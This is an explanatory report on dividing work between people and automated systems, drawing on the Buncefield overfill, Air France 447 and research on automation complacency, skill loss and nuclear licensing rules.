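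## Dividing tasks between people and machines

At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps started automatically, but the designers had left the operators to decide when to stop them. The operators' most damaging decision was to cut the injection of water. Deciding which functions people perform, which machines perform and which they share is called task allocation. Since 1951 psychologists and engineers have proposed several methods for doing it better. The effect those methods would have had is easier to judge in a plant simpler than a reactor, such as a petrol storage tank.

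### The tank at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, could hold 6 million litres. *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, explains the causes of the accident at the depot. It describes two devices that guarded the tank against overfilling. An automatic gauge displayed the level on a control-room screen, with alarms at three heights. Supervisors ran the filling and decided what to do at each alarm. Above the highest alarm was an independent high-level switch, which was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically and sound its own alarm.

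Petrol began to flow into the tank at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The supervisors, who were used to working to the alarms, noticed nothing. The high-level switch did not react either, and the tank overflowed at 5:37. By then it had taken in another 1.4 million litres since the gauge stuck, nearly a quarter of its capacity, not counting a late increase in the flow above 550 cubic metres an hour.

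A cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw it and alerted the staff, and at 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. According to *Buncefield response*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

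Both devices had been unreliable for some time. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and they did not always log the fault. The switch had a test lever that had to be horizontal for the switch to work. Raising the lever simulated a full tank. Lowering it disabled the switch, because the manufacturer had designed the same model to detect low levels in other tanks. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not made its purpose clear. The installers apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off.

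In Perrow's terms, the depot accident was closer to a component failure accident than to a normal accident, because the depot had a high-level switch in case a gauge failed. A tank is also a fairly linear system. A method of task allocation that overlooks something important in such a system is unlikely to do better in a more complex one, such as a reactor.

### Fitts's list

The oldest method comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues. They listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better:

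| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computing |
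| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The method is to assign each task to people or machines, whichever do it better. Later writers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Some entries in the comparison are out of date, especially the one about long-term storage, but engineers can update them and still use the method.

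*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes a more critical view of the approach. Fitts's main remedies for human weakness were training, design and automation. The paper argues that these served partly to fit machines to people, but also to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them. Yet Fitts and his colleagues urged great caution in their report about assuming that someone can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down.

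Under the list, the machine would measure the fuel tank's level all night and close the valve at a fixed limit, while people would choose the tank, plan the deliveries and deal with anything odd. Buncefield divided the work in roughly this way. The list compares a working machine with a typical person, so it gives a designer no reason to consider a gauge that has stopped measuring but still shows a believable number. Perceiving patterns is one of the human strengths on the list, and someone looking at the level might well have spotted that it had stopped rising. But the control room had one screen for all the tanks, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack, behind four others.

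### Automating whatever can be automated

Many designers, without using any list, automate every function they have the technology and budget to automate and leave the rest to the operator. This practice makes commercial sense, and it was widespread even in US military systems, where regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in the design. BioTechnology, Inc., an American human-factors firm, examined the histories of such systems for the Department of Defense and could not find one case in which anybody had allocated functions systematically for a whole system.

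The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its operator instead of removing them. Even a designer who distrusts operators leaves them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are likely to be hard, and nobody has checked that a person can do them together as one job. The operator usually also has to monitor the automation, which affects the operator's skill and attention.

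The supervisors at Buncefield had something like a leftover job, controlling only one of the three pipelines that fed the site. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, including the one filling Tank 912, and the supervisors could not see whether those lines were running or how fast. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. To stop it in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal, rely on a high-level switch or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site. The screen also showed a red "stop" button, but nobody had connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

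Later versions of the gauging system used at Buncefield could sound an alarm when the measured level disagreed with the filling data, which might have exposed the stuck gauge in time. By adding such automation, the leftover approach would probably have improved the machine's share of the work, but not the supervisors' share, which that approach leaves undesigned.

### A procedure for nuclear plants

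After Three Mile Island, the NRC paid for a method of deciding, as part of plant design, which control functions people should perform and which should be automated. BioTechnology wrote it with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) published it as *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*, better known as NUREG/CR-3331. Analysts first describe what each function has to achieve, without assuming whether a person or a machine will perform it. They then apply a set of allocation rules, which Harold Price also described in a 1985 journal article.

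1. *Mandatory allocation.* Some functions have only one possible performer. A regulation may demand automatic action, the place may be too hot or radioactive for people, or the response may have to come faster than anyone can react. In other cases no machine can do the job.
2. *Balance of value.* For the remaining functions, analysts estimate how well a person and a machine would each perform and plot the two estimates against each other. If one is unacceptable, the other gets the function. If both are acceptable and one is clearly better, it is preferred. If both are unacceptable, the engineers have to redesign the function.
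3. *Cost and usefulness.* Where the estimates are close, the cheaper choice wins. A person who has to be in the control room anyway may cost nothing extra.
4. *Support for the person.* Analysts look at the whole job they have put together for the operator. They may give back a function that a machine could do, because without it the operator would lose track of the plant or have too little to do.

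The proposed division of tasks is a hypothesis, which the design team tests by analysis or with operators in a simulator. If the operators cannot do their tasks, the team revises the division and tests it again.

The plotting in the second rule is a numerical version of Fitts's comparison, but Fitts's list has no equivalent of the fourth rule. At Buncefield, analysts would probably have given the final shut-off to a machine, since it is a simple action at a fixed limit after hours of waiting. They would have given deliveries and the choice of tank to the supervisors. A review of the supervisors' whole job should then have shown that they could neither see nor stop the flow they were supposed to manage. The Competent Authority says the risks of control-room operations should have been assessed but were not.

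The procedure would have been less likely to catch the problem with the padlock. Analysts estimate how well a high-level switch performs, and a switch that passes its tests performs very well. This switch became useless because of how people left its lever after a test. An analyst could have discovered that only by also treating maintenance as a function and asking who would confirm that the switch was working again.

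Idaho National Laboratory (2024) still includes the method among existing guidance in a report on how much of a nuclear plant to automate. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, has published its own method, which designers can use to document a large number of task assignments and utilities can use to re-examine old ones. Re-examination would have mattered at Buncefield, where fuel throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s and the supervisors' work had grown with it.

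### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's list and the nuclear procedure mostly treat a function as belonging to a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways of sharing one:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
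2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in good time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
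8. It tells the person only if asked.
9. It tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

A system with a human in the loop is at level 5 or below, and one with a human on the loop is at level 6. At level 7 and above, the person either learns of an action too late to prevent it or never learns of it.

Tank 912 combined low and high levels of automation on this scale. While the fuel was below the top alarm, supervisors made every decision from readings, which is level 1. The high-level switch was meant to close the valves without anyone's approval and then sound an alarm, which is level 7. A designer could use the scale to check that the switch did not need approval, but not to check that it still worked. From the control room, a disabled switch looks the same as a working one that has had no reason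 to act.

### A separate level for each stage

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale in a 2000 article. Its ten levels mainly describe choosing and carrying out an action, but a machine may also do varying amounts of the work that comes earlier. The three researchers divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and let designers set a level of automation for each stage. For example, a radar display may automate nearly all the gathering of information and leave every decision to the controller.

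Divided this way, the Buncefield overfill looks as follows:

| Stage | Who or what had the job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The gauge and, separately, the high-level switch | The gauge stuck, and the switch was inoperable |
| Analysing it | Alarms compared the reading with three fixed levels, and supervisors did any other checking | Nobody compared the level with the flow, for which the supervisors had no data |
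| Deciding | Supervisors, or the switch at the very top | Neither had a signal to act on |
| Acting | Automatic valves, or staff elsewhere after a telephone call | The petrol kept flowing |

As the table shows, the trouble arose in the first two stages, whereas most arguments about human control concern the third. More authority over the valves would have helped the supervisors that night only if they had also known they needed to use it.

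Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens tell designers to choose provisional levels of automation, then consider how these affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, trust in the machine and skills. Designers next consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Where those consequences are serious, the three recommend caution about automating decisions, unless people would have no time to respond. For a fuel tank, this reasoning favours an automatic shut-off, since an unnecessary one only interrupts a delivery. The scheme would also have led a designer to consider a machine that compares the fuel level with the flow.

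Its weak point at Buncefield would have been the gauge's reliability figure. The gauge's 14 failures were missing from the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it was sticking. A designer who took the figure from the site's records would have trusted the gauge far too much.

### Does the comparison make sense at all?

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan attacked the idea behind Fitts's list in a 1963 article. To compare a person with a machine, engineers have to describe the person's task in terms that also fit a machine. Jordan argued that once they can do that exactly, they can build a machine for the task, and it will usually do better. The comparison therefore keeps favouring the machine, and people are given only the tasks that engineers cannot yet automate. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary rather than comparable, because people are flexible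 but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

His first step is hasty, because an exact description of a task does not guarantee an affordable machine that can do it. But he explains how designers can start with a list that looks balanced and end up with the leftover approach.

Dekker and Woods (2002) raise a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. Lists of this kind assume substitution, meaning that a machine can take over one task and leave the others unchanged. They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms what people do, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods would ask how people and machines can get along together rather than who does what.

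Buncefield supports this objection well. The gauge and its alarms did more than relieve the supervisors of measuring. The designers had meant the alarms as warnings, but the eight supervisors came to use them to run the tank, each in his or her own way. Sometimes they let the level pass the "high" alarm and, less often, when storage space was short, they let it reach or even pass the "high-high" alarm. They also brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full. Deciding how far to fill past an alarm had become a regular part of their work, although no designer had assigned it to anyone and the written procedures gave no guidance on it.

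The depot also came to rely more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Management never looked at the two problems together. A designer who assigns functions one at a time can easily miss this dependence, because each device looks adequate as long as the other one works. The fire alarm is an even clearer example. A person had the job of raising the alarm and a machine had the job of starting the pump. Both assignments were sensible, but the combination probably set off the explosion.

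De Winter and Dodou (2014) nevertheless defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat it as a scientific theory, judge it by six criteria, including plausibility, explanatory adequacy and interpretability, and conclude that it meets them all. They also cite a 1997 source reporting that practitioners still used the list, or some variant, more than any other technique. They think it survives because it captures the main regularity in automation, which is that people hand a function to a machine when the machine does it better.

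That may well describe how automation spreads, but it does not contradict Dekker and Woods, who are concerned with what happens to the work afterwards. Popularity is weak evidence that a method is safe, and the figure predates their article by five years. De Winter and Dodou's approach is more practical, though. "How do we make them get along together?" is a good question, but someone still has to decide whether a switch or a supervisor closes the valve. The nuclear procedure is a workable compromise because its analysts compare people with machines and then examine the resulting job. For it to work, they also need to examine that job again once the plant is running.

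### Reactors that need no operator for safety

American nuclear regulation now allows designers to remove the operator from the safety case entirely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) affirmed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes Part 53 as optional and gives its effective date as 29 April 2026.

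Every applicant under Part 53 must submit a function allocation. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* gives designers more options than Fitts's two categories, people and machines. They may assign a safety function to human action, automation, active safety features such as pumps, passive features that work without power, or inherent characteristics, such as fuel whose chain reaction slows as it heats up. Inherent characteristics depend on the laws of physics, so nobody can leave them switched off after a test.

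The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five conditions for a plant to qualify as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The plant must meet the basic safety criteria without any human action assumed in the safety analysis, and both the risk assessment and the function allocation must confirm this. Credible human errors must not be able to disable its safety features, and those features must not need manual operation when equipment fails. Finally, no important human action may be necessary for adequate defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection.

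The automatic injection at Three Mile Island would fail the condition on human error, because it worked only until the crew cut it back. A high-level switch that stops working when somebody forgets a padlock would fail it too. During the consultation, a commenter proposed adding "digital software/controls" to the accepted ways of meeting this condition. The commission rejected the proposal in its published response to comments (NRC, 2026). It said the condition calls for highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features or specially engineered protections against human error, so moving the operator's job into software is not enough by itself.

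These plants still have operators. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, they are "generally licensed reactor operators", unlike the individually licensed operators at traditional plants. There must be enough of them to monitor fuelled reactors continually, and they must be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they work. One commenter called the simulator requirements for their training overly burdensome, since the operators have no safety function. The NRC kept the requirements and said it did not want to discourage contributions these operators might make to defence in depth.

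This is consistent because the safety analysis does not cover everything that can happen. The conditions refer to *analysed* events and *credible* errors, and a normal accident begins with a combination that nobody analysed. Part 53 makes some provision for such combinations by requiring every plant to have engineering expertise available to the shift for situations outside the procedures and training. Every plant must also show directly whether important relief valves are open or closed, which the crew at Three Mile Island had to infer from a light. The shutdown control offers limited protection because heat remains after a shutdown, and that heat melted the core at Three Mile Island. The operators of a self-reliant plant depend on the design to remove this heat, and the rules do not require that they be able to remove it themselves if the design turns out to be wrong.

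### One pilot at the controls

European regulators have been more reluctant to remove a person from the cockpit. Large airliners fly with two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry one or two more so that the pilots can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. A more distant proposal is to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

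The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on flying with fewer pilots and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with present cockpit designs, flying with one pilot in the cruise could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two. They were concerned that a lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated, that a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become fully alert, and that errors would go uncorrected without a second person to catch them.

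A conventional allocation could easily miss that last concern. During cruise, the autopilot flies the aircraft and one person can handle the radio and watch the instruments, so a list of tasks leaves little for a second pilot. Much of the second pilot's contribution is checking the first, which an analyst will notice only by counting the pilot among the components that can fail. EASA's finding concerns today's cockpits and does not rule out a future design that could do the checking. Such a design would have to do more than a self-reliant reactor, which can shut down and cool in place, because an aircraft still has to be flown to a runway if the only pilot awake collapses.

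## What supervising automation does to the supervisor

People who supervise an automated reactor or an airliner in cruise rarely need to intervene. In "Ironies of Automation," Bainbridge explained how operators end up with the leftover tasks, and also examined how monitoring affects a person who may have to take over. She drew mainly on process plants, and the effects she described can affect even diligent, well-chosen operators.

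### Why watching is poor preparation for acting

An operator who takes over from a failed controller has to steady the process by hand, work out what is wrong, and know what the plant has been doing for the last half hour. People learn to do these things by running the plant. Once a machine runs it, they stop learning and begin to lose the skills they had.

The simplest effect of supervising automation is the loss of manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Timing and touch fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. He will also find it hard to tell whether the plant is behaving strangely or he misjudged his last correction.

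Supervisors also gradually lose their knowledge of the plant, and classroom teaching does little to replace it because people remember little of what they have never had to use. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once been manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Supervisors also need time to become aware of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has just been summoned by an alarm has not had that time.

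All this matters most when an operator takes over, which normally happens because something has gone wrong. The operator must then take unusual actions, which require more skill than average. But automation has removed the easier work that would have given the operator practice. More reliable automation makes this worse because it leaves fewer occasions to practise. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

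Asking the operator only to watch and to call someone more expert does not help, because the expert will be out of practice as well. Watching is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites laboratory work from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and at Buncefield nobody did. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

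Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the process can't be saved. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously". This conflicts with Roff and Moyes's advice that designers make systems degrade gracefully. Gradual failure gives supervisors more time, but they can't use it if they don't notice the decline. A system can meet both demands only if it signals each step of the decline.

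Bainbridge collected little data herself, and some of her evidence is anecdotal, such as a plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. Her argument rests on empirical claims about attention, takeover and memory, and psychologists have since tested all of them.

### Missing the failure

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, appears to describe the first of them. In that experiment, 24 adults steered a target with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level while software monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The software corrected those it detected, and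 the person had ten seconds to spot each of the others and press a key.

For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the consistent software caught only about a third. Whether the consistent software was good or poor made no significant difference, so its consistency seems to have been what stopped people from looking.

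The cost of this inattention depends on how well the machine is working. If the software catches a share *r* of the faults, and the person catches a share *h* of those it misses, the two together catch

*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*

If software catches 14 faults in 16, an inattentive supervisor who catches a third of the rest (*h* = 1/3) raises the share of faults caught to about 92 per cent, and an attentive one (*h* = 0.8) raises it to 97.5 per cent. Few managers would notice the difference. If the software stops, the totals fall to 33 and 80 per cent. Parasuraman and colleagues switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with the steady software improved, so *h* is not fixed, but they did not reach the level of the other group.

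"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this, because looking less often at something that rarely fails is a sensible way to divide attention. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. In the second experiment, participants who only had to watch the gauges caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was steady. The defence is weaker for participants whose software missed seven faults in every block.

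*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports complacency in pilots and other experts as well as novices, and finds that simple practice does not remove it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or follow the aid when it is wrong. Automation bias affects teams too, so a second person at the panel is not a fully independent check.

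Research on cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to pool the studies because the findings disagreed. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more once the car was steering, and others had not. Some had found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others had found about the same level as in manual driving. This disagreement is a reason not to assume that an effect found at a laboratory console is equally strong for every machine.

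### Taking over

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to decide what to do about it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the program fail. People who had relied on it took longer to decide for themselves. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to happen next. The loss was smaller when people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

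Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more at each stage of a task and as it moves from gathering information towards acting. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, though the effect on workload was weaker. It also lowered situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information.

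Automation thus improves performance in routine operation but worsens it when the automation fails, and the meta-analysis suggests that designers cannot avoid this tradeoff. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over.

Individual experiments do not all match the average result. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber gave 30 people a control task with various divisions of labour. People recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions, whether the person or the machine had chosen them. Situation awareness was higher when the choice was left to the machine. These findings do not fit well with a boundary at the point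 where the machine starts to choose, and they make it harder to say which part of a job the person should keep.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They agree with Perrow that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not degree, and prefer to build knowledge by observing complex work. Their own experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, published in 2020 as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not reproduce the trade-off. This seriously limits how far the laboratory results apply. Reactor operators work in crews, train constantly and have far more sources of information than a student monitoring four gauges in an experiment.

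These experiments are not enough to conclude that complexity protects people. In most of them, the experimenter plans a single failure and the right response is known. An operator in a normal accident has to recognise a combination of failures that nobody planned. The size of the laboratory effect may not carry over to a control room, but the experiments give no reason to expect operators to do better at the harder task.

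### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected manual skills to deteriorate. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

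This shifts the emphasis of Bainbridge's argument from manual to cognitive skills. But the study included only 16 pilots, and with no measurements from before they flew automated aircraft, it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. *Flying the Needles*, by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016), was less reassuring about manual flying. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and those with little recent practice, notably long-haul captains, flew less accurately. A long-haul pilot may spend most of a month's flying hours in cruise and make only a few landings.

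Recent evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compares examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out *without* the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent across 1,443 patients.

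The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. If the software did cause it, the result extends Bainbridge's argument beyond supervisors, because these doctors still held the instrument, made every decision, and left only part of the visual search to the software.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

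The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 a.m. Universal Time, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that sense airspeed, and the computers had received conflicting speeds. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

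Without reliable speed readings, the flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent a pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and they lose much of their lift. Alternate law lacks that protection and makes the aircraft more sensitive in roll. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took manual control, corrected a roll and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. His colleague announced that they had lost the speeds and that the aircraft was in alternate law.

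The aircraft would have kept flying safely if the pilots had left the nose and engine thrust roughly where they were. Instead it climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick, and the automatic trim responded by moving the horizontal tail further nose-up over about a minute.

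The blocked probes cleared quickly. According to the BEA, the left-hand speed reading was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. But by then the aircraft was stalling, and the stall soon made the readings unusable because air was reaching the probes at too steep an angle from below. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, just before the stall warning stopped.

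The stall warning stopped although the stall was getting worse. The computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the airflow whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without that angle they could not give a warning. Later, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning returned. Raising the nose again could silence it. At one point the pilot thought they were flying too fast. The aircraft fell at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

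Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Two people who had been monitoring a quiet cruise suddenly had to fly by hand and diagnose an instrument failure. But the BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The airline had never taught them these skills, so the skills had not faded from disuse. The stall warning's silence was a design fault that would have misled a well-practised crew too, though such a crew would probably not have pulled the nose up in the first place.

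The accident only partly fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident. Engineers knew that ice could block the probes, Air France had just started to replace them, and a procedure existed. But the way the 60-knot limit interacted with a pilot's attempts to recover from a stall is much closer to the kind of unanticipated interaction Perrow described.

Barshi writes that the aviation industry still struggles to move pilots from on the loop to in the loop in time, and cites Dekker and Woods's description of some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". The Airbus's automation was not silent when it disconnected, since it immediately alerted the pilots that they had control, but it did not indicate why in terms they could use.

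### The corrections nobody investigates

The BEA also reviewed earlier cases in which A330s and the closely related A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise and the crews kept control. These cases became known only because investigators searched for them after another crew had failed, and no one searches for most successful corrections.

The best-known figure for how common such corrections are comes from *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by PARC/CAST, a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry. The report drew on accident and incident files and on records from observers who sat in the cockpit on ordinary flights. It found that pilots dealt with aircraft malfunctions on about 20 per cent of normal flights. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks in this way and that the aviation system relies on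 them to do so.

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA compared that figure with ten years of accidents. They estimated that pilots managed a malfunction on roughly 157,000 flights for every accident involving human error. The common remark that human error causes most accidents leaves out these successes. Many of the malfunctions were minor and would have harmed nobody if the crew had ignored them, and nobody knows how many would have ended in an accident.

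*The ironies of human factors* gives a theoretical reason to take these corrections seriously. It argues that designers treat variation in human performance as a problem to remove, although procedures, training and automation would seldom work if people did not adapt them to circumstances.

The observers' figure and the laboratory results can be reconciled. Pilots who encounter a fault on one flight in five get regular practice in dealing with faults. Bainbridge makes much the same point about plants with frequent alarms, whose operators get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. She predicts trouble with *rare* events, so pilots' skill with common malfunctions is not evidence against her argument. Nor does it show that they would cope with a combination nobody had seen before. But it does show that supervisors make a great many small repairs, and a designer who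 removed the supervisor would have to find another way to make them.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In a 1996 article, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of this. Participants at first caught few of the failures of an automated engine monitor. Some then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes, and when the automation resumed they detected significantly more failures than participants who had not.

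In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched a task between a person and software every ten minutes. Automating the monitoring or fuel task improved people's steering, though practice generally reduced such benefits, and nobody's manual performance suffered afterwards. They note that this does not settle what happens when the automation runs for long periods. Ten minutes of manual control is an easy and promising way to restore attention, but neither experiment could test whether it preserves a skill over a career.

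Keeping the person involved in decisions has a more mixed record. It helped in the navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, and *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) found that people responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision than under full automation. But in the 1999 experiment with 30 people, performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Bainbridge describes a similar result from 1980, in which operators with a computer aid made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Asking for someone's approval keeps them involved only if they do some of the thinking, which takes time and effort.

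The participants who missed two-thirds of the failures did so even though they knew the software was imperfect, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Making the automation less predictable worked in the laboratory, but airlines will not install autopilots that fail more often just to keep pilots alert, and Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting such a system.

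Simulators can give pilots practice in events they may never meet in service. During its investigation of the Flight 447 accident, the BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying at high altitude, including the approach to a stall and recovery from one. Such training could well have helped the crew, because instructors know what a stall is and what to do about it. But instructors cannot program a simulator with faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies instead of specific responses, using events that the instructor knows about and the trainee does not. She also saw a problem with training operators mainly to follow procedures, since they are in the control room to supply the intelligence that the procedures lack.

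## How much time and information an operator needs

An operator can make up for gaps in the procedures only with enough time to think and reliable information. Engineers can partly measure both. They can calculate how long a tank takes to overflow and count the alarms that reach the operator in the meantime. Designers in nuclear power, the process industries and aviation all make assumptions about how quickly a person can respond, ranging from half an hour to about four seconds.

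### Half an hour in the control room

Nuclear plant designers analyse a set of accidents that the plant has to withstand, called design basis accidents. They assume that operators do nothing useful during the first part of each accident, so whatever the plant needs in that period has to happen automatically.

In Britain, operators should not have to act to keep a nuclear plant safe for about the first 30 minutes after a fault. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that if a fault could become dangerous within about that time, the safety systems should start automatically and work without help. They must also have enough capacity to run unaided for that long, including, for example, enough cooling water that nobody has to start another supply sooner.

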